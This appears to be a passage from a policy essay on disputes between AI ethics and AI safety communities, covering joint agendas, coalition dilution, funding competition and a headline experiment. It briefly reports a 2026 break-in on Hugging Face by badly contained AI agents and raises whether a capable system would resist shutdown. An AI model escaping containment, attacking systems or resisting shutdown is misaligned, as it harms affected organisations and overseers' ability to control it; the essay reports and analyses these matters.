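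Researchers have since drawn opposite conclusions from the episode. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the moratorium as evidence that the two communities share a critique of unrestrained AI development. They also cite the founding of DAIR, although DAIR published one of the sharpest attacks on the letter. Bristow and colleagues say such attacks drew wider attention to the split. The letter's 31,810 signatures cannot settle which reading is right, because the total does not show how many signatories worked in AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues' reading fits the documents better, but the quarrel was more about priorities than policy.

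### The argument in steps

The complaint about the letter is one case of a general argument against joint agendas, which runs as follows:

1. Money, staff and attention are limited, so a joint agenda must put some harms ahead of others.
2. Partners who rank harms by magnitude and urgency will put catastrophe first.
3. They will then postpone work on present harms, or redefine those harms so that they matter only as steps towards catastrophe.

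Critics rely on different parts of this argument. Mitchell's remark is about priorities, which a letter implies whether or not its authors state them. Roytburg and Miller describe, without judging it, a "Distraction Argument" that combines scarcity with postponement. In this account, talent, funding and attention go to unlikely disasters, and marginalised people have to wait for fair treatment until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". DAIR's authors consider catastrophe imaginary, so they deny that it deserves a high priority. They also need the claim about scarcity, since an imaginary risk would do little damage if it took nobody's time.

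Arithmetic supports the claim that a joint agenda will prioritize catastrophe. If people rank harms by expected loss (probability multiplied by size), a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 800,000 deaths. Few harms from deployed AI come near that figure, so extinction ranks first unless its probability is minute or the ranking also counts something else, such as injustice. Urgency can favor present harms, because a family wrongly refused housing by software needs help this month.

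Someone can consider future AI risks more serious than present harms without wanting to postpone work on the present harms. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who considers replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias, but adds that bias and discrimination are "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström also finds that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that safety researchers who speak to him almost never complain about ethicists' actual work.

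Bristow and colleagues suggest that a single institution can give different teams responsibility for different concerns, so that the partners don't have to rank the harms. But somebody still has to decide how many people each team can hire.

Even an agreed ranking doesn't tell that person to give everything to the top item. Suppose a foundation has £10 million for both kinds of work, and each has diminishing returns, so that four times the money produces twice the benefit. Suppose also that work on catastrophe does twice as much good as work on present harms at any given budget. If x is the amount for catastrophe in millions of pounds, the foundation should maximise

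2√x + √(10 − x)

The maximum is at x = 8, which leaves £2 million for present harms. If each community had £5 million of its own before the merger, critics could still fairly call this displacement, because funding for AI ethics would have fallen by £3 million. With a fifth of the joint fund, it would return to £5 million only if the fund grew to £25 million. The effect of a joint agenda therefore depends on how much new money it attracts as well as on how the partners rank the harms.

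Häggström makes a similar point about attention. He treats the two fields as parts of a larger one, the study of AI's consequences for society. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for the larger field, one part gains only what the other loses. But warnings about extinction may also draw people to the whole subject, and the early evidence he cites leans that way. This is a good answer to critics who assume that attention is fixed, since a newspaper reader who got interested in AI through a story about extinction may go on to read about biased hiring. It is less helpful where the limit is real, as when a ministry can pass only one AI bill a year and can fit only so many clauses into it.

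His other reply is that critics who call catastrophe imaginary should explain where the argument for it fails, but seldom do. Meredith Whittaker, for instance, dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 makes it harder to dismiss loss of control in this way, though a break-in by badly contained agents is far less serious than extinction. The attack also supports the point in DAIR's reply that the people who build a system are accountable for it, since the agents could not pay for the damage.

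### Who sets the order

The critics discussed so far have objected to the priority given to catastrophe. Two 2024 papers in a *First Monday* special issue on AI and power examine the people who gave it that priority. According to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

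The harsher paper is by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for overlapping movements including effective altruism, transhumanism (which favours using technology to enhance human beings) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper, in which Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They answer that much of the motive comes from values rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people who pursue AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers evade accountability.

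If Gebru and Torres are right, an ethics researcher who joins a safety agenda may wait a long time for work on the harms she studies, and may also lend her reputation to the project that causes them. Gebru and Torres would prefer researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. For example, a hospital can test software that reads mammograms because it knows which mistakes matter, but nobody can list every mistake that an all-purpose system might make.

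Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the acronym explains anything, since it refers to a loose set of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. The objection is strong because people with such beliefs want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants nobody to build superintelligence, while others who share his interest in transforming humanity want to build it as soon as possible. Tracing a movement's origins also doesn't refute its arguments. For example, whether a capable system would resist being switched off is a question for experiments and theory, regardless of who raised it first.

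The paper's practical advice overlaps with part of AI safety. Its call to stop trying to build an all-knowing system is closer to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence than to the plans of OpenAI or Anthropic. These objections don't refute the paper's charge about accountability, but critics have to prove it company by company, for example by showing that a firm answered a complaint about underpaid data workers by talking about protecting humanity.

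*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, makes a more modest argument. It describes how a typical recruit joins a student group, reads Bostrom, finds the online forums and ends up at a technology company. It also examines the community's funding. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed many of the community's organisations through his FTX Future Fund. The community continued after the fund collapsed with his exchange within a year.

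In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, Ahmed says that the AI safety community was not very big in 2022 but had a lot of money. She says it built its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, which supply journalists and policymakers with figures on how many people fear AI. It also helped create research grants of about $20 million through the US National Science Foundation. By her account, researchers had been studying biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after faulty face matches for years before this.

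Her account suggests that the richer partner in a joint agenda may set the priorities before the first meeting. It can bring a poll, a draft that already puts catastrophe first, and staff to revise the draft overnight, while a professor who studies welfare software may have only an afternoon to spare. Catastrophe can then take priority without anyone having to argue that it matters more.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites the study but doubts that the community has much power. He describes people from many countries and professions, including biologists, law professors and AI developers. This is weak evidence of variety, because his definition of the community is so loose that it might include anyone who thinks AI will worsen existing social problems. He is more convincing when he notes that the moratorium letter made headlines but did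 nothing to slow AI development. The movement had not won its main demand by May 2024, so it had hardly captured policy, though it could still have absorbed grants and news coverage.

Ahmed says the AI safety community is using institutions as their designers intended, not corrupting them, and that AI ethics could do the same if it found the donors. Her team chose to study only the safety community, so the study is good evidence of how that field grew, but it doesn't show that this growth shrank AI ethics.

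Redefinition is a separate danger, and a broad definition of "safety" could offer some protection against it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as safety research. An audit for racial bias would then qualify without being connected to catastrophe. But they find that researchers and organisations in the field tend to talk about safety in ways that conflict with this definition. An ethics group that signs up to "AI safety" in the broad sense may later find that its partners mean it in a narrow sense.

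### Naming discrimination and working on fairness

If joint agendas turned discrimination into a talking point, papers that deal with both AI ethics and AI safety should mention it more often than other papers but work on it less. In their content analysis, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this pattern for both fairness and transparency in all three small groups of papers that are not disengaged.

| | Range across the three groups | Disengaged papers |
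|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, as a risk | 41.67–50.00% | 35.43% |
| Fairness and inclusive design, as a remedy | 18.06–25.00% | 29.71% |
| Automation, access and environmental harms, as a risk | 36.11–40.63% | 26.86% |
| Transparency and explainability, as a remedy | 3.39–9.72% | 18.62% |

The individual differences are not significant after correction. The similarity of the three groups makes chance a little less likely, but displacement is still a poor explanation, because the confrontational papers show the pattern too. Half of these 32 papers name discrimination as a risk, and a quarter work on fairness methods. Most of their authors come from AI ethics, and they reject the safety field's framing, so a joint agenda can hardly have pushed their fairness work aside. The gap in this group is also only one or two papers, since eight work on fairness methods and the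 disengaged rate would give nine or ten.

The figures on transparency fit the more ordinary explanation given earlier, that papers about the relation between two fields are generally less technical. To test for displacement, someone would have to follow individual researchers and see whether those who joined a joint project then did less work on fairness than similar colleagues who did not join.

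### The UK institute that stopped focusing on bias

Government bodies provide a more direct test, because they publish their remits. The British government set up the publicly funded AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with what was, in effect, a joint agenda. According to the policy paper that introduced it, the institute would test for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and also for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Early in its work, the institute examined whether a language model gave different career advice to people of different class and sex.

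On 14 February 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The department said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

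This seems to support the displacement argument only in part. The institute had covered both kinds of harm but dropped discrimination, and its ministry justified the change by citing the seriousness of the remaining risks. However, the institute also gained a team to study fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms too. The change moved attention from some present harms, such as hiring models that mark down applicants because of their names, to others, such as scams that use cloned voices.

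The timing suggests that politics mattered more than the logic of a joint agenda. The safety community had at least as much influence on the institute in 2023 and 2024, when it was testing for bias. Between the institute's founding and its renaming, Britain elected a new government that wanted AI to produce economic growth. In its press release, the government presented the change as part of its growth plan. Three days before the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against ideological bias in AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive AI.

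The exclusion of "freedom of speech" also fits this explanation. A minister who wanted to reassure Washington might have mentioned it, but nobody ranking risks by possible deaths would have needed to. The government also dropped the word "safety", a change the safety community had no reason to want.

Some explanations for the announcement are less political. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, so the announcement may partly have described what its staff were already doing. Britain also has regulators for equality and data protection, and a minister could reasonably leave discrimination to them. Neither point explains why the government publicly ruled out work on bias.

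A joint agenda may still have made the decision easier. An official who wants to drop work on discrimination for political reasons can say that weapons are more serious, and few people will disagree. But Britain might never have had a government team that tested advanced models for bias if the founders of a safety institute hadn't included the subject in its remit. If so, the joint agenda gave AI ethics a temporary gain, which lasted from 2023 to 2025.

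### Joint work that kept present harms

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by a large group of experts for some 30 governments, is the closest published document to a joint agenda. Its January 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, environmental damage and loss of control. The February 2026 edition concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept sections on labour markets and on criminal uses of AI-generated content, but no longer had one on bias.

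The Future of Life Institute has paid more attention to present harms since critics accused it of ignoring them. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, it published a letter with the youth group Encode Justice asking for three US policies against both current and future harms. Its 2026 project with Florida on harm from AI companions went further by including practical help for people in distress.

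These cases count against the claim that joint agendas drop present harms in general. Fraud, child abuse images, harmful chatbots and lost jobs each remain in at least one of them. Discrimination has been cut back the most: the UK institute renounced it as a topic, the international report dropped its separate section on it, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration left it out. Political controversy is the likely reason for the declaration's omission, and it explains the wider pattern better than the scale of the harm does, at least in Britain and America. Almost everyone wants to protect children from chatbots, while a minister who takes up racial bias can lose an ally. Scale can't explain the pattern, since biased hiring software probably affects more people than AI companions do.

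An ethics group considering a joint agenda has more to fear from its partners' wish to avoid conflict than from their calculations about extinction risk. Before signing, it could ask for the text to include a commitment to work on discrimination, with a named team and a budget, and see which partners object.

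## The claim that broad coalitions dilute catastrophic-risk priorities

People in AI safety also complain that joint agendas can push catastrophic risks aside. Suppose a safety group wants a law to stop companies from releasing models that could help someone make a biological weapon. To win votes, it joins forces with unions, parents' groups and opponents of data centres. Two years later, Congress passes an AI law that pays for retraining, sets age limits for chatbots and restricts data centres' water use. Each measure may be good, but none of them addresses biological weapons.

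A broad coalition could dilute catastrophic-risk priorities in three ways. The partners may bargain away the measures that address catastrophic risk. They may be unable to revise their demands when the evidence changes. Or the safety group may lose its reputation for technical competence because people associate it with its partners' weaker claims and more extreme members.

Some evidence suggests that coalitions drop demands, though it comes more from how they campaign than from the texts they sign. The claim that they become unable to revise their demands is still a prediction. Opponents have attacked AI safety much as critics feared, but the attacks do not seem to have hurt its reputation much so far.

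### How demands drop out

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the fullest version of the complaint. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he urged donors and policy organisations to stay away from attempts to build a popular movement. Shortly afterwards, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

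Leicht argues that most supporters of AI regulation were not persuaded by arguments about loss of control, so organisers would have to appeal to existing worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies, and keep the message simple. He expects those worries to dominate the coalition, because organisers can easily tell members to oppose a data centre but may not be able to tell them what to do about extinction this month.

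Politicians' incentives would make this worse. A movement influences legislators by promising that its members will reward those who do what it asks. If the members of a conflationary alliance want "AI regulation" in general, a legislator can earn the reward with any AI law, and the easiest one to pass may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

In *The Flood*, Leicht later criticised an advertising campaign that looks like an example of this dilution. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a prominent safety advocacy group, ran the campaign against the congresswoman Lori Trahan. The advertisements attack preemption, a federal override of state AI laws, and link it to civil rights violations and school shootings. Leicht says they do not discuss the safety merits. But this is one campaign, described by a critic, and a group that leaves a subject out of its advertisements can still raise it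 in meetings with legislators.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a similar programme. It promises a future in which AI is "safe, democratized, and fair". Its five workstreams cover policy coordination, the design of AI systems, cooperation among middle powers, messaging and markets. None is specifically about catastrophic risk, although a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped to found the coalition. Work on catastrophic risk could still fit under policy coordination.

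The texts that coalitions sign are better evidence of what they have agreed, and they give the complaint less support. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* range from the AFL-CIO's technology institute to PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence. More of its principles deal with loss of control than with labour and children combined, whereas averaging the members' demands should have reduced the topic to a line or two. This is probably because a safety organisation convened the meeting, an advantage that safety groups lack when they join a coalition convened by others.

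According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the international summits of 2023 and 2024 focused on AI safety, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* treats Paris as a case of institutions paying lip service to safety while sidelining catastrophic risk. The agenda did broaden as catastrophic risk lost prominence. But governments set that agenda, and several of them wanted investment and growth, so the summit is weak evidence of how unions or ethics researchers would change a safety group's demands.

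### Whether staying narrow would help

In April 2026 Transformer put Leicht's worry to people who want a mass movement. Alex McCoy of Humans First replied that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. Transformer also cited a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A safety group that stays out of coalitions may therefore keep its demand undiluted but find that nobody considers it.

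This is a good reply, because dilution is a loss only if the group would have achieved more on its own. But the poll also supports Leicht. If a safety group's allies rank extinction last, they will give up the provisions on extinction first when a legislator asks them to shorten the bill.

McCoy thinks the coalition partners have more in common than their lists of worries suggest. He calls jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms", and says the underlying problem is a small set of investors and executives whom nobody holds to account. Some people in effective altruism have argued similarly that the two communities need not settle whether AI systems are stupid or nearly superintelligent, because a few companies impose the risk on everyone else either way. Their remedy is to stop those companies from making that decision for everyone. Others in the movement want experienced organisers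 from unions and other campaigns to lead the effort, since safety researchers have little practice at organising.

The argument from concentrated power works well for demands such as outside inspection, but less well for deciding who should hold the power instead. A government could take over the leading laboratories and keep racing with another country. Or companies could publish their models' weights, which would spread power widely but also make misuse harder to prevent. A common opponent gives the partners a reason to work together, but they still have to agree on a remedy.

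PauseAI US tries to prevent dilution by setting a condition for joining. Felix de Simone, an organiser there, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A truck driver who fears for his job and a researcher who fears extinction can both join, but neither can negotiate away the demand for a pause. This is an incompletely theorized agreement in which the organisers choose the action in advance. The condition will make the group smaller than it would otherwise be.

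Narrow movements can lose their priorities too. In a discussion of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, one reader argues that safety-minded people avoided the left, joined AI companies instead, and ended up helping those companies race each other. Nobody can know what they would have achieved in a left-wing coalition, but the example illustrates how a group without popular allies still depends on others, such as employers and donors, who can also change its demands.

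In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) questions whether extinction was ever the core of the field. She and Gyevnár reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards. She argues that a broader mandate would make coalitions easier to build because software security experts and ethicists would see their expertise recognised. She also argues that laws could target specific, observable failures without asking lawmakers to judge predictions about superintelligence.

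Her figures show that much safety work already has value for people who do not fear extinction. They do not refute the claim that broad coalitions dilute priorities, because a small share of the papers may address most of the danger. A law that targets observable failures could also miss a failure that nobody has observed yet, the kind that worries Leicht's intended readers.

### An audit law, written three ways

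Independent audits are a fair test of the complaint, since both communities want them. The table sets out three hypothetical laws, one that each community might draft and a compromise between the two.

| | Ethics draft | Safety draft | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces an audit | Anyone who uses AI to decide on jobs, housing or credit | The few companies that train the most capable models | Large AI developers |
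| When | A year after launch, then yearly | Before the company uses a new model itself, and again before release | Six months after release |
| What auditors examine | Error rates by group, and the treatment of people the system rejects | Help with weapons, hacking ability, concealed capabilities | "Safety and fairness" |
| Who sees the results | The public | A government body, in confidence | The public, in summary |
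| What can follow | Compensation, suspension | Refusal of permission to release | A fine |

Both original drafts would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, give auditors a legal right of access, protect employees who talk to them, and punish companies that mislead them. The compromise can keep all four rules, so it is better than no law.

The ethics side loses coverage of AI users who are not large developers. For example, no auditor would review the decisions of a landlord who uses AI to screen tenants. Applicants he rejected would get a summary about the model instead of full results they could use in court, and they would have no right to compensation.

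The safety side loses mainly on timing, and it loses more than it appears to. Suppose a developer's hiring software wrongly rejects 100 qualified people a month until an audit finds the fault. It will have rejected 1,200 people if the audit comes after a year, and 600 if it comes after six months. The ethics side therefore does better on timing under the compromise than under its own draft. But suppose a new model helps somebody release a pathogen two months after launch. An audit before release might prevent this, while audits at six and twelve months would both come too late.

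Compromise therefore does the most damage to measures that work only in full. Many measures against catastrophe are of this kind because they have to be in place before the event. Measures against present harms more often do good in proportion to how much of them is kept, although a ban on a discriminatory practice may also achieve little if it has a large exception.

The partners could avoid averaging their drafts by passing both as separate chapters of one law, or by trading, so that the safety side gets inspection before release and the ethics side gets coverage of landlords and employers. Either would preserve what each side needs most. But the bill would face more opponents, since landlords, banks and employers would lobby against it alongside the AI companies.

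Keeping a bill narrow doesn't guarantee that it will pass, either. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill fairly close to the safety draft, applied only to very large models and required safety plans and yearly outside audits. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of his stated objections was that the bill regulated models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

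### Whether a movement can change its demands

Leicht's argument about changing demands depends on how little anyone knows about good AI safety policy. The right policy varies with how close Chinese models are to American ones in capability, and with whether companies improve their models mainly in training or by giving them more computing power when they answer questions. A movement founded in 2023 might have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Leicht thinks both demands had become unworkable by 2025. A small group of experts can quickly drop such a demand, but he thinks the members of a mass movement would see that as a betrayal, and the movement might split.

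Movements also need a way to tell whether they are winning. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing supporters, because everyone can see whether fewer people die. There is no comparable measure for the risk of extinction. Leicht adds that apparent victories can mislead. If public pressure persuades a company not to release a dangerous model, the company may keep using it internally, where outsiders know even less about it.

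The comparison with climate campaigns mostly supports him. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the many climate groups can disagree on tactics because they share one goal, to slow and reverse warming. She wondered whether the groups concerned with AI could ever agree on one. Mandatory incident reporting might provide a rough measure of progress. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force has ordered the creation of reporting mechanisms. But the number of reported incidents would probably rise at first because more companies were reporting, and a fall in small incidents would not prove that a large one had become less likely.

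Leicht's historical example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind a single demand. He argues that nobody could transfer this coalition to another issue, since UKIP, the party most associated with leaving, did badly after the referendum. But UKIP's former leader, Nigel Farage, later gathered many of the same voters in a new party, Reform UK, around migration and the charge that the elite had thwarted Brexit. It won about 14 per cent of the vote in the 2024 general election. So a movement can change its demands, but this one did so by following its supporters' anger. A safety movement would need to follow technical evidence, sometimes towards a demand that its members like less.

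The Future of Life Institute has changed its demands without obvious trouble. It moved from a pause to a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, and one of its staff later signed the Humans First letter on mandatory testing. But each time it asked people to sign a new text, which those who disliked the change could decline to do, and this is easier than persuading existing members. PauseAI would be a better test because its demand is in its name. The condition of entry that protects its US branch from dilution may also make it slower to change course, but no event has yet forced the group to decide whether to do so.

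### What association costs

The rest of Leicht's case concerns credibility, which he says AI safety could lose in two ways.

A broad coalition's public support could look manufactured. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht thinks the moratorium's opponents succeeded partly because senators believed the opposition was real. Politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 activists, but they treat the activists as a sign of what many other voters feel. If a donor turns out to have recruited and trained the activists, politicians can no longer read them that way, and may discount genuine supporters as well.

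Another concern is that the public could judge careful researchers by a movement's most extreme members. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum, though Transformer reports that the group condemned the attack unequivocally. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. The Center evidently thought the association would harm it. Sherman said he regretted the language.

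Extreme groups can also help moderate ones. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but her organisation concluded from its research that the protests drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht accepts that this can happen when outsiders can tell the moderates from the radicals. He doubts that outsiders could do so in AI safety, where the same few donors might fund both.

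On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, according to NPR's guide to the factions, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The backlash took much the form Leicht had predicted. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. He argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted the accusation, and says it gained sway with several politicians and even the White House. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public about AI risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, identifies effective altruism as the main target.

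Attacks on AI safety's ties to effective altruism fit poorly with the argument against broad coalitions. Effective altruism was funding AI safety long before anyone tried to form an alliance with unions or churches, so opponents could have made the same attack on a movement with no partners. Broad alliances may even weaken the attack, since it is harder to describe the American Federation of Teachers as a front for a few Californian donors.

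There is also little sign yet that the attack has worked. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future, a political committee that launched with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Soares used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but about six members of Congress came by one recent meeting in Washington with urgent questions. Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title Leicht had cited as an early sign of how crude a movement's message would be.

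These are early results from an unusual month. The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation may have frightened lawmakers so much that they would have met with any movement. Donations also measure enthusiasm better than credibility. If memories of the summer fade, the accusations could still do the damage Leicht predicted.

### Displaced workers and security officials

Courting one partner can make it harder to win another, even when nobody finds either of them embarrassing. Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* describes two promising strategies. A safety group could ally with workers who lose their jobs to AI and try to pass a large bill that benefits both. Or it could keep its politics beyond reproach, so that security officials turn to it after somebody misuses AI on a large scale. To win over the workers, the group would have to sound sceptical of technology and support restrictions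 on employers. Officials might then conclude that its security advice came with a left-wing economic programme attached.

Leicht proposes dividing the work among different organisations. One could be openly Republican, another could be close to the unions, and some could do research and leave campaigning to others. They should air their real disagreements in public. If one made a bad bet, the others could then point to their record of opposing it. He thinks they could not do this over SB 1047, because outsiders saw the safety organisations as one group and blamed most of them when the bill failed.

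Leicht is therefore less opposed to breadth than the title of his essay on movements suggests. The essay also recommends narrow groups with their own causes, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Leicht and Transformer's interviewees want parents and workers to campaign on AI, but disagree about whether those people should belong to one movement with safety in its name.

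The plan's weak point is its funding. Leicht says that a narrow group protects the rest of the field best when outsiders do not see it as mainly a safety group. But if safety donors pay for it, a journalist who finds out will have a better story about manufactured support than an openly named safety movement could provide. Leicht warns against pretence and hopes that groups with a real party or subject of their own will attract other donors. Until they do, organisations that look independent may have to depend on the same few donors.

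Humans First is trying the opposite approach by promoting an "America First" platform while employing McCoy as head of its "left coalition". If left-wing partners stay after a fight over that platform, the two audiences are easier to combine than Leicht believes.

### A coalition that does not depend on superintelligence

Most people in this dispute assume that warnings of extinction deserve a place on the agenda, and argue about how to keep them there. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption. They think the warnings, though usually sincere, are wrong and make good policy less likely.

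In Persuasion's July 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people are researching them. But he compares AI with electricity and expects its effects to take decades because of bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the safety community that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. Even after COVID-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar neglect of cyberattacks that could disable much of the internet, and of slow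 damage to institutions such as journalism. They credit effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the safety community about how to reduce catastrophic risk. They see AI as amplifying existing dangers, so they object to treating biological weapons as an AI problem to solve by aligning models. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach, which means making society better able to withstand disasters and recover from them. It argues that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

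If they are right, Leicht and his critics are both defending the wrong priority. A coalition that dropped extinction from its demands would lose nothing of value, as long as it still demanded protection against pandemics and cyberattacks. Its natural members would be public health officials, network engineers, insurers and regulators, who would not need an opinion on superintelligence. It would include more professions than AI safety does now, but its demands would be narrower than those of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. They would not include a ban on building superintelligence and would probably not mention the human experience.

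AI safety advocates reply that resilience helps only if someone survives the disaster to recover from it. If an uncontrolled system could outpace everyone defending against it, better-prepared hospitals would not be enough. The disagreement is thus largely about how fast AI systems will gain power, a factual question that neither side can yet settle.

Some policies can be pursued before anyone settles whether broad coalitions dilute catastrophic-risk priorities. For example, a law could require companies that make DNA to order to check each request for dangerous sequences. This would make a biological attack harder whether the attacker got the design from a textbook or a chatbot, and a safety researcher could support it without giving up anything they want from an audit law.

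## Competition for funding and public attention

Some critics fear that joint agendas delay action on present harms, while others fear that they weaken the focus on catastrophic risk. Both groups assume that AI ethics and AI safety compete for something limited. A minister's time is limited, but public attention and charitable giving can grow.

### Shares and amounts

Complaints about competition can be about a field's share of the total or the amount it receives, and the two can move in opposite directions. If donors gave the two fields $100 million in one year and $180 million a few years later, while the share for AI ethics fell from 40 to 30 per cent, the amount for AI ethics would rise from $40 million to $54 million.

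| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $100m | $180m |
| Share for AI ethics | 40% | 30% |
| Amount for AI ethics | $40m | $54m |
| Amount for AI safety | $60m | $126m |

If an ethics researcher says that her field's share of funding has fallen by a quarter, and a safety researcher replies that the field's budget has grown by 35 per cent, both can be right. With this fall in share, ethics would lose money only if total funding grew by less than a third. Neither figure shows what ethics would have received if safety had not grown. If donors would have given ethics $60 million in that case, its budget is $6 million smaller than it would have been, even though it rose by $14 million.

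The amount of funding a field receives, rather than its share, matters most when the price of its work doesn't depend on the other field. Interviewing tenants rejected by software costs about the same however much safety groups spend. But if both fields hire machine-learning engineers, the richer one can drive up salaries. If salaries rise by half, $54 million hires only as many people as $36 million did before. And if the total is fixed, as with the sessions at a summit, a smaller share is also a smaller amount.

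Some well-known complaints are about the share of funding and attention that AI safety receives. Häggström quotes one that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". DAIR's objection that hype "overshadowed" the sensible parts of the pause letter is similar. Other critics say that present harms now get less funding or attention than they did. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote Melanie Mitchell's view that the idea of an existential threat "takes the focus away" from more important things. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, has likewise said that putting hypothetical harms first diverts money and legislators' attention. Growing budgets for work on present harms would count against Mitchell's and Buolamwini's claims, but not against complaints about shares.

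### Do extinction headlines make people worry less about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on this question, with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, involved 4,800 Americans.

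In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI could cause them (capability), how likely they were within ten years (likelihood), and how significant they would be if they happened (impact). The first experiment measured capability, the second likelihood and impact, and the third all three.

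The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, with weaker statistical support. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. P is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figure accounts for the number of hypotheses tested; Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance.

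| Immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
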